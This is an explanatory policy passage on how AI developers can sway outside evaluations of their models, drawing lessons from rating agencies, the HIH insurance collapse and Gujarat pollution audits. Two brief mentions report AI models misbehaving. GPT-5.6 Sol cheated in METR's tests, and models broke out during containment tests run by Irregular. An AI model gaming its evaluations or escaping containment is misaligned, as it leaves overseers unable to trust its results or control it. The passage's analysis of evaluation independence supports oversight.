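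Because both agencies rated the same companies, the gap between their ratings can't come from one agency having safer clients. A constant difference in method could explain a gap, but not why it grows with the value of the client, unless valuable clients are also harder to rate.

In a second study from the same year, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single rating agency. The surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations (complicated bundles of debt) more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements also helped predict which ratings the agency would later cut. So an organisation may employ people who see a problem and still sell the opinion of those who don't. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if the staff who negotiate with developers also edit the reports.

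### HIH and its auditor

The Australian insurer HIH went into provisional liquidation in March 2001 after years of setting aside too little for claims. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had completed a routine audit in July 2000 and concluded that HIH was financially healthy, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*.

The government appointed a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, under the judge Neville Owen. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* lists the causes from his 2003 report, starting with under-pricing and under-reserving. HIH had charged too little for the risks it took on, and it acquired more under-reserved business when it bought another insurer and expanded in Britain and the United States.

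Owen's report, as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003), traced most of the possible wrongdoing to a "misconceived desire to paper over the ever-widening cracks". Owen did not find that large-scale fraud had caused the collapse. Managers had spent heavily because they mistakenly believed the business had the money. HIH is therefore a better example of optimism bias than the Gujarat plants, whose auditors invented figures.

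Insurance Journal (2003) reported that Owen criticised Andersen for not fully examining the accounts it was supposed to audit. People preparing to sue Andersen had already accused it of approving accounts in October 2000 that showed HIH's assets exceeding its liabilities by A$940 million. The provisional liquidator later estimated that HIH owed at least A$2.8 billion more than it owned. Some of the difference between these figures may have arisen after October, or because a failed company's assets sell for less, but these reasons are unlikely to explain all of it. Insurance Journal (2001) also reported concern about a conflict of interest, because three of HIH's directors came from Andersen.

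The Australian government responded to the concern about personal ties with two rules, neither of which changes who selects and pays the auditor. Its bill required a partner who had worked on a company's audit to wait two years before becoming a director or senior manager there. It also stopped more than one former partner of the audit firm from holding such a post at the same company (Australian Treasury, 2020).

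Owen also criticised Australia's regulators, who did not depend on HIH for work, for not spotting the problems and acting sooner, so Andersen's fee does not fully explain the collapse. An independent reviewer has one less reason to overlook under-reserving but can still miss it.

### What an AI developer controls

A developer can influence an outside test without paying for a favourable answer. It may choose the evaluator, set the deadline, narrow the question, limit access or restrict what the evaluator can publish. The Code of Practice rules out an evaluator that depends on the developer, but it leaves most of these decisions to the developer or to the contract between them. The Gujarat systems and the European Commission's own tests divide them differently:

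| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | External test under the Code | Test by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Plant | Researchers, at random | Developer | Commission |
| Who pays? | Plant | Central pool | Developer, if anyone | Commission |
| Who decides what to examine? | Regulator | Regulator | Developer and evaluator | Commission |
| Who controls access? | Plant and auditor arrange visits | The same, plus unannounced re-checks | Developer, which promises "appropriate" access | Commission, which can request what employees have |
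| Who receives the report? | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Developer, and the AI Office if confidentiality terms allow | Commission |
| Does anyone repeat the tests? | No regular re-checks | A fifth of readings | Not required | Not required |

AI developers have more control over what a review covers than the Gujarat plants had under the old system. The plants could pick a lenient auditor, but the regulator decided which pollutants every auditor had to measure. An AI developer can agree with its evaluator to test a model's hacking ability for two weeks and leave out manipulation.

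The 29 percent falsification rate in Gujarat may not apply to AI evaluators, because the auditors there competed on price to produce a document that hardly anyone read, while journalists, rival researchers and governments read AI evaluations closely. A friendly AI evaluator is more likely to accept a narrow question, stop when the time runs out or put its doubts in a footnote than to falsify results. Any of these can make a report give too favourable an impression even if every sentence in it is accurate.

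Evaluators who accept no fee have less reason to please the developer, but they still need its permission to see the model. METR, for instance, could not have studied Anthropic's internal data without an invitation. An evaluator that needs access to the best models to attract staff and donations and maintain its reputation may hesitate to offend the companies that grant it. Anthropic's promise not to veto the findings of the METR team embedded at the company reduces this pressure.

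Developers could still pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. A public body could collect a levy from each developer, hire the evaluators and tell them what to test. No evaluator would then lose income by giving a developer a bad result.

Re-checks would also be practical. Suppose an evaluator reports that the invented developer's model completes 32 of 100 hacking tasks, but a more skilled team could get it to complete those 32 and another 15. If that team repeats 20 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, there is about a 97 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the 15. One extra success might be luck, but it would justify repeating the other 80 tasks.

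The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings suggested that the auditor had not done the work. Two honest AI evaluators can differ by 15 points because one is better at eliciting the model's abilities. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have reason to keep to familiar methods, and both might miss the same abilities. It would be better to reward evaluators for demonstrating abilities that others had missed, as long as someone checked that the model had not cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol did cheat in METR's tests.

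### Reputation, and a shortage of evaluators

Paid evaluators have reasons to be careful. One that passes a dangerous model may lose the trust of governments and other clients, and if it publishes its methods, other researchers can find its mistakes. Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They found some evidence that Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, and they think reputation works better in markets with only a few firms. But they add that recent American experience suggests even a highly concentrated market needs regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable. Andersen had a great deal of reputation to lose when it approved HIH's accounts, since it was one of the world's largest accounting firms.

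Concern for their reputation can make reviewers more careful only if people learn when they were wrong. People tend to discover errors about a model's abilities much sooner than errors about the chance of a catastrophe, so paid reviewers are easier to trust on what a model can do than on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A more practical objection to the Gujarat model is the shortage of qualified evaluators. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked on the plants, and auditors offered more capacity than the new system could use. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model for weapons or hacking risks, and the same few appear repeatedly in developers' reports. Evaluators must also be able to keep the model contained, as the break-ins during tests run by the contractor Irregular show. If only three evaluators were suitable, a lottery might assign a biological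 risk to the one that knows least about biology.

Instead of using a lottery, a public body could choose the best qualified of the three, and the developer would still be unable to pick the most lenient. It could also keep the same evaluator for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a reviewer needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's internal systems.

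A shortage of qualified evaluators can even strengthen the position of an evaluator that the developer chooses. If only three organisations can carry out a credible test, a developer that drops one after a bad result has few alternatives, and people will notice. But the Code's exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one returns some bargaining power to the developer.

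### Yearly audits of the whole company

An audit of an AI developer could reveal whether it follows its own safety policy or ignores warnings from staff, which testing its model will not. An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for such audits annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law is binding, unlike the pledge that six technology companies signed at the White House.

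A legal duty prevents a developer from skipping the audit in a year when it expects bad news. But HIH had auditors, and the law required the Gujarat plants to have an audit every year. Gujarat also certified its auditors and limited how long they could serve one plant, yet the auditors still misreported 29 percent of readings. Policymakers should therefore not expect too much from accrediting AI evaluators, as the think tank interface proposed, or from scoring them, as the AI Office plans. Either measure would help keep out unskilled evaluators, but a developer could still look for the most accommodating one on the approved list.

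The scope of a company audit matters as much as the choice of auditor. If the law requires the auditor to check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the audit will be a process review, and the hypothetical developer could pass every year with the same 40 percent limit and the same weak tests.

A stricter law could have the regulator appoint the auditor, pay for the audit through a levy and send a second team to repeat part of it. It could also require the auditor to send its full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so that the auditor and developer could not agree on softer wording first. The regulator would then have to act firmly on moderately bad results as well as terrible ones, which Gujarat's regulator mostly failed to do.
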